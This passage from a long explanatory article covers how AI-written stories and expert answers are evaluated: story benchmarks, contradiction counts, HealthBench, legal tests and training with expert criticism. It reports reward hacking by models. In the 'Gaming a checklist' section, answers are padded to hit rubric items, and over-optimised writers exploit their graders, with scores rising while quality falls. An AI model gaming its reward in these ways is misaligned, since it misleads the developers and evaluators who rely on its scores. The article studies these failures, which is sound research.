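The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's and the model's. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did, but its average score was well below the average for human summaries. Labellers agreed almost 80% of the time on which of the model's summaries was better.

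Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries of any of their parts, because mistakes in the summaries of short passages carried over into the summaries built from them. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage.

### Why a novel's merit is harder to divide

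A summary has to leave out details, but a judge of a novel can't know in advance which ones are safe to omit. Wu and colleagues give the examples of a mystery, where a detail's importance may become clear only at the end, and of a growing love or resentment, which may build through signs too small for any chapter summary to mention.

Suppose the story about the two brothers became a novel. Owen keeps the cork float from his father's boat in chapter 1 and throws it into the harbour on the last page. A summary of chapter 1 would probably report the sale and omit the float. A judge who read only the summaries or only the last chapter would find the ending arbitrary.

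A summary also hides a book's pacing, because it may give 80 slow pages and one quick scene a paragraph each. When an image returns in slightly different words, its effect depends on wording that the summary has replaced. Judging pages separately still works for faults within a page, such as most of those the LAMP editors corrected, but the separate marks can't be combined to measure how well the pages work together.

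### Six hundred novels and their readers

*What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) used the opinions of people who had read the books for pleasure. Its dataset, LongStoryEval, covers 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025, averaging 121,000 tokens each. It includes each book's average Goodreads rating and 340,000 reviews in total.

Language models found more than 1,000 aspects of books that reviewers had mentioned, and the researchers sorted these under eight headings. Five concern the book itself: plot, characters, writing, setting, and themes. The other three concern the reader's experience: emotional impact, enjoyment, and whether the book met expectations.

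They then compared three ways of giving a book to an AI judge:

- **Chapter by chapter.** The judge scores each chapter after reading a summary of the earlier plot, and a program averages the scores.
- **Running review.** The judge updates one review and its scores after every chapter, as a reader's opinion might change.
- **Summary.** The judge sees a plot summary, an analysis of the characters and a few excerpts that show the style.

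They also gave the judge the whole text at once if it fitted within the judge's limit of 128,000 tokens. The table shows how well the judges' overall scores matched readers' ratings, measured by Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of books that the judge and the readers put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Zero means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

| What the judge reads | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V2.5 |
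|---|---|---|
| Whole text at once | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| Running review | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Summary | 0.134 | 0.144 |
| Chapter by chapter | 0.152 | 0.151 |

Even the best of these results, a tau of 0.15, is weak. It means that the judge put about 58% of pairs in the same order as readers did, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did worst when they read the whole text, writing reviews that could have been about many books. But those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones handle long texts better.

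Yang and Jin also trained their own judge, NovelCritique, on 176,000 reviews of 450 of the books. It has 8 billion parameters and reads summaries. On the other 150 books it scored 0.277, which means it put about 64% of pairs in the right order. To achieve this, the researchers corrected for strict and generous reviewers and removed some reviews with extreme ratings, because people with moderate opinions are less likely to write a review.

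This is a clear improvement, but the judge learned to predict popularity on Goodreads, where people mostly rate books they expected to like. It is also given each book's genre and premise, so it may partly have learned which kinds of book get high ratings. Summaries from a much cheaper model worked about as well as GPT-4o's, which suggests that such judges rely more on a book's broad outline than on its details.

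### Whether readers care about prose

Yang and Jin conclude that, of the five headings about the book, plot and characters influence ratings most, and setting and writing least. All three headings about the reader's experience were important. If Yang and Jin are right, a reward based on ordinary readers' ratings would do little to improve a model's sentences.

However, they measured how closely the AI judge's mark for each aspect, such as writing, followed readers' overall ratings, without using readers' own marks for that aspect. A weak relation for writing could mean that readers don't care much about prose, or that the AI judge can't tell good prose from bad. The trained judge's results point towards the second explanation. When GPT-4o worked from summaries, its marks had a tau of only 0.045 for writing, compared with 0.153 for plot. For NovelCritique, the trained judge, the two values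 were nearly the same, at 0.241 for writing and 0.271 for plot.

Another reason the researchers suggest is that most of these books are about equally well written. Publishers may have rejected the badly written ones. A model's drafts haven't been screened this way, so prose could matter more to readers of machine-written novels than these figures indicate.

### Counting contradictions

In 2026, consistency became a common test for systems that write long stories. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Microsoft and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 requests for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An AI judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, looks for passages that might conflict and compares them in pairs. It has to quote both sides of every contradiction and assign it to one of 19 types, such as a change in a character's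 appearance, an impossible date or an abandoned plot element. The score is the number of errors per 10,000 words.

GPT-5 did best, with 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, or about one in 88,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.520. GPT-4o made 0.711, even though its stories averaged only 1,241 words and so had fewer details to keep consistent. The number of errors rose roughly in proportion to length. Typically, the original fact appeared in the first third of a story and the contradiction near the middle.

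To check the judge, the researchers had another model write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate errors. The judge found 550 of them, and two professional web novelists found 171. The novelists earned $1 per story and finished all 200 within two days, so the result doesn't show that programs read more carefully than novelists. But it suggests that a hurried reader misses most small contradictions, so removing them may improve the score more than the reading experience.

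### Keeping track of 100,000 words

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, wanted to extend this test to novel-length stories but found that the judge reported too few errors in long texts. In stories by an early version of their system, it found an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000, so the reported rate per 10,000 words fell by half. The longer stories weren't necessarily more consistent, since the judge couldn't list every contradiction in a text that long. The researchers therefore had it read the whole story but report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words.

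Their system, NSTAgent, works with existing models and needs no further training. A model first writes an outline, which then stays fixed. Before each chapter, the model receives the outline and a structured set of notes in three parts:

- where each character is, what they want and what they know
- past events that aren't in the outline
- promises the story still has to keep, such as a planted clue or an unanswered question

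After writing the chapter, the model updates the notes. It can also search or reread earlier chapters. For comparison, a simpler system used the same outline but rewrote a plain summary of the story after every chapter. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words in the part of the story the judge checked.

| Story length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, notes | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, notes |
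|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.17 | 6.39 | 6.65 | 6.83 |
| 20,000 | 10.92 | 8.35 | 8.97 | 7.70 |
| 50,000 | 11.46 | 8.91 | 9.10 | 7.69 |
| 100,000 | 11.82 | 7.24 | 9.37 | 7.22 |

The notes made no significant difference to GPT-5.6 Luna's short stories, but they reduced its errors by almost a quarter at 100,000 words. The reason is visible in a story about a videotape that implants false memories in anyone born after 1990, which makes birth dates important to the plot. With the summary system, a doctor says in one chapter that she was born in 1961. A later summary changes this to "approximately 1963", and near the end she gives her birthday as 6 February 1963. In the version with notes, her birth year stays the same once she has stated it.

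The notes can also preserve a mistake. In another story, Bishop Armitage became Bishop Haldane in a later chapter. The model copied the new name into its notes, and the name Armitage never appeared again. The model could have checked the earlier chapters, but GPT-5.6 Luna rarely used the search tool.

### How far to trust the count

Wan and Chen tested their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by inserting obvious contradictions into stories. It detected all 120, including some where the two statements were about 101,000 words apart. So at least one recent model can connect distant facts when the contradiction is conspicuous, but the test provides little evidence about subtle ones. The judge also falsely reported the kind of contradiction being tested in 6 of 24 pairs of passages that didn't contain one, and it tended to list one real contradiction under several types.

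The counts also depend heavily on the judge and its instructions. Without notes or summaries, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 5.4 in this study when each type of error counted only once per story. The older GPT-5 scored 0.113 in the study by Li and colleagues. The newer model is unlikely to be nearly 50 times as inconsistent. The two studies used different judges and different selections of requests, and changing the instructions alone nearly tripled the number of alerts on one set of stories. The scores are therefore useful for comparing systems under the same judge, but they don't give the true number of errors in a book.

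No outside reader assessed any of these stories. The researchers checked the judge's alerts on 20 short stories and the quotations in their case studies, and they say their conclusions are about the measurements, not readers' experience. An AI judge gave the 100,000-word stories with notes about 9.2 out of 10 for writing quality, but there are no human scores to check that rating against.

### A story by several models

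*From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) describes Magnet, a system that divides the writing among several models. Each character has its own model, which proposes the character's next action. A critic rejects actions that are vague, repetitive or out of character. A narrator, Claude Opus 4.7, chooses among the remaining actions and writes a paragraph, and the system updates a shared record of the story's world. When the characters reach their goal, or make no progress for 15 rounds, another model sets a new goal. Every 40 rounds, the new goal moves the story into a different area of life, for example from a conflict at work to one in the family.

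The researchers compared Magnet with three other systems at 20 and 100 pages, using five stories per system at each length. The 100-page stories ran to between 50,000 and 60,000 words. Two small AI models acted as editors. They wrote critical comments on the whole story, five random sections and five random sentences, and also gave marks out of 100 at each of these levels. These are the results at 100 pages:

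| System | Critical comments | Average mark | Mark for the whole story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 200.7 | 71.0 | 81.5 |
| StoryBox | 105.4 | 78.7 | 86.2 |
| StoryWriter | 106.4 | 74.1 | 77.3 |
| Magnet | 86.4 | 79.6 | 80.0 |

Magnet received the fewest comments and the highest average mark, and the paper presents it as the best system. But StoryBox received a clearly higher mark for the whole story, even though the same two editors found about twice as many faults in its stories at that level (28.8 comments, against 14.2 for Magnet). Five stories are too few to explain this with confidence, but the result is a good reason not to treat a low number of faults as a measure of merit.

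Claude Opus 4.7 wrote Magnet's prose, while GPT-5.4 wrote the prose for StoryBox and StoryWriter, so some of the difference between the systems may also come from the models rather than the methods.

The researchers again did the human check themselves. They read samples of the AI editors' comments without knowing which system had written the story, and agreed with 136 of 160 comments by one editor and 132 of 160 by the other. This shows that most complaints had some basis in the text. The check didn't measure what the editors missed, and the researchers didn't ask independent readers which story they would rather finish.

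### What a contradiction count leaves out

A dull, repetitive book could have no contradictions, and Wan and Chen acknowledge that counting them misses flat style and repeated phrasing. The count can also penalise good writing, because Li and colleagues don't separate mistakes from deliberate contradictions. If a narrator claims in chapter 2 that he was at home on the night of the murder and admits in chapter 30 that he was at the harbour, the judge may record an error even if the contradiction is the point of the book.

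The type closest to literary structure is the abandoned plot element, a promise that the story never keeps. With GPT-5.6 Luna at 100,000 words, the rate was almost the same with notes (1.90) as with summaries (1.94), even though the notes included a list of unkept promises. Even a perfect score would show only that the story returned to each promise, since the explanation for a clue can be dull or obvious.

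A contradiction count would be riskier as a reward than as a test. A model trained to lower the count might leave out ages, places and the colour of the boat, because it can't contradict details it never mentions. These are the kind of detail the LAMP editors added.

Wan and Chen tried such training on a small scale, with a 4-billion-parameter model. Half the reward was for accurate notes, a quarter for consistency and a quarter for writing quality, and AI judges scored all three. Contradictions fell from 15.6 to 12.1 per 10,000 words, and the writing score also improved, from 4.8 to 5.2 out of 10. However, this was one training run, tested on 20 requests for 10,000-word stories.

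### What a publisher's approval would show

The decisions of publishers and prize juries make a poor training signal, even though both can judge a book as a whole and have professional reasons to be selective. Publishers consider sales and the author's reputation as well as the book's quality, and an acceptance doesn't show which parts of the book succeeded. There are also few such decisions to learn from.

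Approval is even harder to interpret when people suspect that an author used AI. If a novel wins a prize and a critic alleges that a machine wrote it, the prize shows that the jury admired the text, but not who produced it. The author may deny using AI, or may have used it for an outline, a few paragraphs or most of a draft and then spent a year rewriting.

An AI detector's score can't prove whether a person or a model wrote a book. Pangram missed nearly all of the fine-tuned models' imitations of well-known authors, and even a high score doesn't show who invented the plot, rejected the bad versions or decided how the book should end. Researchers would need the drafts and a record of who wrote and changed each part before they could use a prize-winning novel to judge what a model can do.

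## Expert checklists in medicine, law and research writing

Experts in medicine, law and research now write rubrics, and an AI judge checks an answer against each item. The results show which parts of the answer succeeded, unlike a publisher's yes or no. These rubrics work well enough that developers also use them as training rewards. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how models answer health questions.

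### How doctors' criteria become a score

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message the model must answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create it. It has 48,562 criteria, almost ten per conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

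Doctors wrote the criteria for each conversation and gave each one between −10 and +10 points. Negative points are for harmful or misleading content. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the scoring rule:

score = points earned ÷ total of the positive points

A result below 0 counts as 0. Suppose someone writes that their father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, has fallen and hit his head, and asks whether he can have ibuprofen for the headache. A model replies: "Don't give him ibuprofen, because it raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin. Paracetamol is safer. Let him rest at home, and call a doctor if he vomits or seems confused." (The question, answer and criteria are invented.)

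| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says he needs a hospital check now | +10 | No | 0 |
| Warns that ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding | +6 | Yes | +6 |
| Lists danger signs such as vomiting or confusion | +4 | Yes | +4 |
| Uses words a layperson understands | +3 | Yes | +3 |
| Suggests that he can safely stay at home | −9 | Yes | −9 |

The answer earns 4 of a possible 23 points, a score of 0.17. It is clear and mostly correct, but it recommends rest and leaves out what the family most needs to know, which is that the father should go to hospital. If it had recommended hospital instead, it would have scored 1.

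Ravichandran and colleagues give a real case that works the same way. A clinician asked about a patient with haemophilia whose bleeding wouldn't stop and whose blood pressure was falling. The model got 7 points for recommending fluids but missed 8 because it gave no specific dose of clotting factor. It also didn't say to call for emergency help, so it missed the 10 points one criterion offered for doing so and lost 10 under another for the omission. The total was −3 out of 25, which counts as 0.

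*GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival test, objects that HealthBench's doctors gave no clear reason for weighting one item more heavily than another. It derives its own criteria from published medical guidelines.

### Doctors and the AI judge

OpenAI had GPT-4.1 judge whether an answer met each criterion, then compared its judgements with doctors'. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 out of 1 on a measure that weights recognising met and unmet criteria equally. Its agreement with doctors and the doctors' agreement with one another both ranged from 55% to 75%.

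Borgohain and Mariathas also analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 doctors. Typically, two doctors checked the same answer against the same criterion, and the doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said yes 77% of the time, so two of them answering at random in that proportion would have disagreed in about 35% of cases. That makes the kappa roughly 0.36, slightly lower than the 0.41 that Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts reached on their fourteen questions about stories. The comparison is loose because those stories differed sharply, which made agreement easier. The doctors' verdicts also covered only the 34 criteria that recur across conversations, and most of these criteria call for a judgement of quality. Doctors may agree more on a specific item such as "mentions fluids".

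Even so, medicine's advantage doesn't seem to come from unusually strong agreement among its experts. A clearer difference is that the AI judge agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. The AI judges of 2023 came nowhere near that with stories.

The doctors disagreed mostly about particular answers, and differences in strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. They tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones, although this is partly inevitable because the same votes define both quality and disagreement. When a question lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high. Real medical uncertainty made no difference to the odds. This suggests test designers could reduce disagreement slightly by supplying the missing facts. Fiction writers often leave facts out on purpose,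 so supplying them could ruin a short story.

### Current scores

The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.32 on HealthBench, and o3 reached 0.60 in 2025. The Decoder reports that o3 and GPT-4.1 matched or beat answers written by doctors. OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't usually answer patients like a chatbot would, so the format may favour the models.

A harder test, HealthBench Professional, followed in April 2026. It has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). About a third came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. In September, Vellum listed GPT-6 Astra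 at 63.4, Claude Fable 5 at 60.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5.

OpenAI wrote this test and ran its own models on it, but its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) also reports a comparison that doesn't depend on a checklist score. Doctors answered typical health questions without using AI, and a separate panel of doctors compared their answers with models' answers. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the doctors' answers. If that result holds up outside the company, years of work on medical checklists have coincided with answers that doctors prefer to those written by other doctors. OpenAI says doctors have reviewed more than 700,000 responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics.

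### Turning a checklist into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used checklists to train a model. They worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and took about 20,000 medical questions and as many scientific ones. Each question had its own rubric, usually of seven or eight items. The reward for an answer is

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

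where c is 1 if the answer meets an item and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the item's weight. Essential items weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Warnings about likely mistakes weigh 0.9, and an answer earns them by avoiding the mistake. An answer that meets an essential and an optional item but misses an important one gets 1.3 ÷ 2.0, or 0.65. With a single item that a program can check, the formula becomes an ordinary verifiable reward.

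A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and reinforcement learning favoured the higher-graded ones. The best results came from a looser method, in which the judge read the whole rubric but gave one overall mark from 1 to 10. Compared with a judge that gave a mark without any rubric, this raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% and the score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by 7%. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points. The GPQA-Diamond gain is stronger evidence, because that test has correct answers. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini graded the finished model as well as the training answers, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly.

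Another experiment compared different sources of guidance on 1,000 HealthBench questions:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Reward from a judge with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Reward from a judge that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

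Gunjal and colleagues say that even the weakest rubric clearly beat the judge with a reference answer, but the difference was only 0.3 points. Most of the improvement over an unguided judge came from giving it either a reference answer or a rubric. Rubrics based on a reference answer added about four points and did as well as rubrics written by people.

That is encouraging for medicine, where one good answer contains much of what any other should, but less so for fiction. A model could turn a published story about two brothers and a boat into a detailed rubric, but an equally good story might meet almost none of it.

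### Gaming a checklist

Writing more is the best-documented way to raise a score without improving the answer. A longer answer has more chances to mention something on the checklist, and irrelevant advice doesn't lower the score unless a criterion penalises it. HealthBench Professional therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer loses about six points (OpenMFM, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026).

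A model can also make up for a serious failure with small successes. In Gunjal and colleagues' formula, four optional items together outweigh an essential one. Some tests prevent this by setting a minimum. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of them.

Negative criteria catch only the mistakes that somebody predicted. When Gunjal and colleagues removed these criteria from their AI-written rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that predicting a model's worst mistakes takes human experience that the AI models writing the rubrics lacked. Removing the labels for each item's importance raised the score slightly, to 38.8%, so the exact weights may matter less than *GAPS* implies.

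These weaknesses are more dangerous in training than in testing because of over-optimisation. In Ye and Benton's work on short stories, a rubric failed when used as a reward.

### Research reports and legal work

Checklists can also grade much longer documents. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), again from Scale AI, tests "deep research" systems, which search for sources and write a report. Experts wrote more than 2,500 criteria covering facts, reasoning and clarity. The project took over 2,800 hours of human work, more than an hour per criterion. The leading systems of 2025, from Google and OpenAI, met under 68% of the criteria on average. They mostly failed by missing context that the request implied but didn't state, or by reasoning poorly about what they found. So experts can write criteria for unstated needs, at least when they know what a competent researcher would infer.

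Tests of legal work are often stricter, because a brief with one invented citation can be worse than no brief. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, developed a set of 120 assignments, including drafting questions for witnesses and reviewing leases. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, runs a version of the set called LAB-AA. An answer earns full credit only if it meets every requirement, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that one material factual error reduces its score to zero.

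OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* gives November 2026 results for the company's own product, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with a legal search index and special instructions. Astra for Law earned full credit on 20.8% of the assignments, or about 25 of them, compared with 15.0% for GPT-6.2 Astra without these additions and 13.1% for the best model from another company. OpenAI chose these comparisons, but outside organisations ran the tests. The leader may depend on the test, since PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranks first on legal and tax benchmarks.

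A second set of results shows how much the scoring rule matters. Practising lawyers wrote the 208 questions in Vals AI's Legal Research Bench. Astra for Law earned 90.9% of the available points but gave a fully correct answer to only 53.8% of the questions. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a model that meets each of a task's 20 requirements 95% of the time, independently of the others, will pass only 36% of the time. This rule suits a client who needs a usable document, but as a training reward it would often give every draft a zero, leaving the model nothing to learn from.

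Neither rule measures whether the prose is good. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new model writes more directly and with less filler. That may be true, but a count of legal requirements can't confirm it.

### Comparing finished work

In GDPval, another OpenAI test, professionals judge a piece of work as a whole. The test is based on the real work of people in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Models produce what a professional would, such as a presentation or a spreadsheet. Human judges compare the result with an expert's version (MPost, *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.2 With Enhanced Capabilities*, 2025).

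OpenAI reports that GPT-5 scored 38.8% and that GPT-5.2, about four months later, scored 70.9%. The score includes ties, so 70.9% doesn't mean that judges preferred the model's work that often. OpenAI has since moved to a second version with longer projects, and says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra.

A judge who compares whole documents can reward a choice that nobody thought to put on a list, so this method is a closer model for judging fiction than a checklist is. It also has the drawbacks of readers' votes on stories, including the time needed to read both versions. OpenAI offers an automated grader for 220 of the tasks, which saves that time but again raises the question of whether an AI judge shares the experts' taste.

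### Which literary judgements fit on a checklist

Checklists work in these fields because a good answer has required content, such as the instruction to go to hospital. Experts can list errors in advance, and each profession has shared conventions for what a treatment plan or a legal memo should do. Parts of literary judgement are similar. The table applies a checklist to the invented novel about Owen, his brother and their father's boat.

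| Part of the judgement | Possible criterion | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Owen is the elder brother in every chapter | A narrator may contradict himself on purpose |
| Point of view | Chapter 1 contains only what Owen could know | The rule has to suit this book, since many novels enter several minds |
| Cliché | No stock comparisons between grief and the sea | A character may speak in clichés |
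| Voice | The narrator sounds like nobody else | Good drafts may have completely different voices |
| Surprise | The ending is unexpected but fits | Naming the right ending in advance would remove the surprise |
| Justified rule-breaking | Every broken convention serves the book | The reason may appear only on the last page |

The first three criteria will have exceptions, but an editor can usually point to the sentence that breaks the rule. A model trained on them would probably make fewer mistakes. The last three only restate the question. A judge must already be able to tell whether a broken convention serves the book, and the criterion doesn't help with that.

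Expert agreement alone doesn't explain this division. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts agreed more closely about subtext than about cliché, although a cliché is much easier to point to. Skilled readers can reliably recognise subtext in a story in front of them, but it is much harder to specify in advance which words would create it in every possible story.

### A checklist for one story

An editor might reply that this is an argument against general checklists, and that the boat story needs a different checklist from a ghost story. A rubric for this story alone could add eight points if readers realise, before anyone mentions it, that Owen has kept his father's cork float, and subtract six if the narrator explains what the float means. Both items concern subtext, and an AI judge could plausibly check them.

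Gunjal and colleagues' results support part of this reply. A model trained with the same general criteria for every question, such as "the response is concise", did worse than one trained with a separate rubric for each question. They concluded that general criteria miss what a particular question requires. Their best method also used the rubric as a guide to one overall mark instead of adding up points, which would give a judge of fiction some room to forgive a broken rule. But this evidence comes from medicine and science, where the question largely determines what belongs in the answer.

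A request for a story leaves far more open. The item about the cork float is useful only if the draft contains a cork float. An editor who writes the rubric before seeing any drafts must either keep it general or decide much of the story in advance. Deciding in advance could still produce good work, but the editor would have done much of the inventing, and a draft with a better idea would lose points for leaving out the float.

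The editor could instead read each draft and write criteria specific to that story. But Gunjal and colleagues' model wrote 16 answers to each question, and one rubric covered all 16. Sixteen different stories would need 16 rubrics, and after reading a draft, an editor may find it quicker to write a paragraph about what is wrong with it than a rubric.

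## Training with written criticism from an expert

Ye and Benton tested whether paragraphs of criticism can train a model to write better stories. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 took the place of a human expert and also scored the finished stories, so the results show how well a small model learned to write stories that a larger model scores highly.

An editor can judge a short story without much trouble, but a model in training writes stories far faster than any editor can read them. Ye and Benton studied how few stories an expert would need to read if the expert explained each verdict.

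### A weak writer, a weak grader and a strong critic

The writer was Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters. It was trained on 500 requests for stories of about 1,000 words, each with a suggested topic of one to five words, and another 150 requests were kept for testing. A second copy of Qwen3-8B, the grader, scored the stories during training. Claude, a much stronger model, wrote a detailed critique of each story it received, then scored the story from 0 to 100.

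Claude's instructions described a particular taste. A great story had to be logically coherent and technically strong, and any departure from this had to look intentional. Clichés, explicit philosophising and overwrought prose counted against a story, but any theme was acceptable. Claude's scores were still somewhat noisy, with a standard deviation of four or five points when it graded the same story several times.

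The researchers repeated the experiment in a second field, where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 played the expert.

### Training, stopping and correcting

The method is a loop:

1. The writer trains by reinforcement learning, with the grader's scores as the reward.
2. Every so often, the expert scores a sample of the new stories. If its scores have fallen, over-optimisation has set in and training stops.
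3. The expert criticises the stories that the writer is producing now.
4. The grader learns from this criticism.
5. Training resumes with the updated grader.

Ye and Benton tried two ways of teaching the grader. The first changes only the grader's instructions. Claude compares its own critiques of ten stories with the grader's, then writes a rubric meant to correct the grader's blind spots. It does this 20 times. The three rubrics that best reproduce Claude's judgements on 800 test stories are then used together to provide the reward.

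The second way is to fine-tune the grader on Claude's critiques until it can write similar ones. Fine-tuned graders stayed reliable for longer during training, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the expert's score to fall.

### How much of the gap the criticism closed

To compare the methods, the researchers needed a ceiling. They found it by using Claude's own scores as the reward throughout training, which raised the average score by 39 points. They then measured

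performance gap recovered = (score after training − score before) ÷ (ceiling − score before)

A method that raises the score by 19.5 points therefore recovers 50% of the gap.

The paper gives only a rough figure for the ceiling, on the order of 100,000 expert scores. It also reports that the rubric method used about 3,000, or 50 times fewer, which implies roughly 150,000 for the ceiling. The other counts in the table follow from the reported savings in the same way.

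| Source of the reward | Stories the expert read | Gap recovered | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained grader | Only enough to decide when to stop | 8% | 3 |
| Grader with rubrics | 3,000 (50 times fewer) | Up to 35% | 14 |
| Grader fine-tuned on less criticism | 7,500 (20 times fewer) | About 80% | 31 |
| Grader fine-tuned on more criticism | 50,000 (3 times fewer) | 100% | 39 |
| The expert's own scores | 150,000 | 100% by definition | 39 |

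Nearly all the benefit of the rubrics came from the first update. By later rounds, the grader was giving the writer's stories close to full marks, and new instructions no longer changed its judgement much. Most of the 3,000 readings also went into choosing between rubrics and watching for over-optimisation, so very little of the expert's time produced criticism that the grader used.

Other low-effort methods did no better. Showing the grader examples of Claude's critiques mostly failed. It did as well as the rubrics when each topic had its own examples, but that took about 5,000 readings. Using the criticism to rewrite the writer's instructions, without training the writer, did not improve the writing.

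Rubrics were even less useful for the stronger model, Haiku 4.5. They recovered about 35% of the gap, while an untrained grader recovered 39%. Fine-tuning on criticism still recovered the whole gap, with a tenth as many readings. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so small differences mean little, but the advantage of fine-tuning over rubrics is large in both fields.

### Why a score was not enough

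In another run, the researchers trained a grader on as many stories as the most successful one, but only on Claude's scores, without the written criticism. Over-optimisation began within 200 training steps of every update, whereas the grader trained on full critiques went 800 steps between updates and recovered the whole gap.

They also tried withholding the scores. The grader received a story with Claude's critique and wrote its own assessment. The researchers discarded any assessment that mentioned the critique and trained the grader on the rest, so that it would learn to reach similar judgements without seeing a critique. This closed about 80% of the gap, as much as the same amount of criticism with scores.

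Human experts may use a scale as differently from one another as the LAMP editors did. Asking them only for a written paragraph avoids this problem.

A score or vote alone doesn't show what the judge was reacting to, so a grader trained on it may rely on whatever is easiest to detect, such as length. That mistake is much less likely if the judge criticizes, in writing, a story's last paragraph for explaining what its cork float means.

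This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately from the grading method. The score-only grader had to output a number immediately, while the others wrote an assessment first and so did more work on each story. Some of their advantage may come from that extra work rather than from what they had learned.

The result also seems to conflict with LitBench, where graders that wrote out reasons predicted readers' votes less well than graders that didn't. But LitBench tested graders on existing stories, while here the writer was constantly adapting to the grader. A grader can predict verdicts well on a fixed set of stories and still be easy to fool. Each update sharply improved the score-only grader's agreement with Claude on the current stories, but a few hundred steps later the agreement had collapsed again.

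### Criticism of the stories a model writes now

A model's writing faults change as it trains. Its first stories might stop abruptly, so a grader learns to reward endings that resolve something. Five hundred training steps later, every story might end with a reconciliation on a beach, and a grader trained only on the early stories would not have learned to penalize that.

Ye and Benton have good evidence that it matters to keep collecting criticism as the writer trains. They used the graders from three successive rounds of criticism to train three fresh copies of the writer, one per grader. Training with the second- or third-round grader recovered the whole gap, but training with the first-round grader, which had seen criticism only of the untrained writer's stories, did not.

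The later graders had also seen more criticism, which could explain some of the difference. But all three graders agreed with Claude about equally well on stories like those the writer produced before training. The later graders did better only after several hundred steps, when the stories had changed, which suggests that seeing the newer faults was important.

An archive of corrections has the same weakness as the first-round grader. The LAMP editors corrected paragraphs written by models from 2024, and a model trained with a reward based on those corrections will eventually develop habits the editors never saw.

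Ye and Benton also looked for a way to predict whether a grader would be a safe reward. During training, the writer produces eight stories for each request, and what counts is a story's advantage, meaning how far its score lies above or below the average of the eight. For a small amount of training, the change in the expert's score should be roughly

change ≈ η × average of (expert's score × grader's advantage)

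where η depends on the size of the training step. If the grader tends to favour the stories the expert favours, the average is positive and the expert's score should rise.

In practice, the formula was too optimistic and often predicted improvement while the expert's score was falling. The researchers suspect that some failures, such as incoherence or overlong stories, happen too suddenly for the formula to predict. In one run, the score dropped sharply when the stories became extremely long and began switching between languages. The writer was also hard to repair once it had been over-optimised, so the expert has to keep checking it.

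The researchers also couldn't reduce the number of readings needed by being selective about the stories. Choosing those on which the grader's scores varied most, or on which it disagreed most with Claude, worked no better than choosing at random.

### Whether a hundred critiques could be enough

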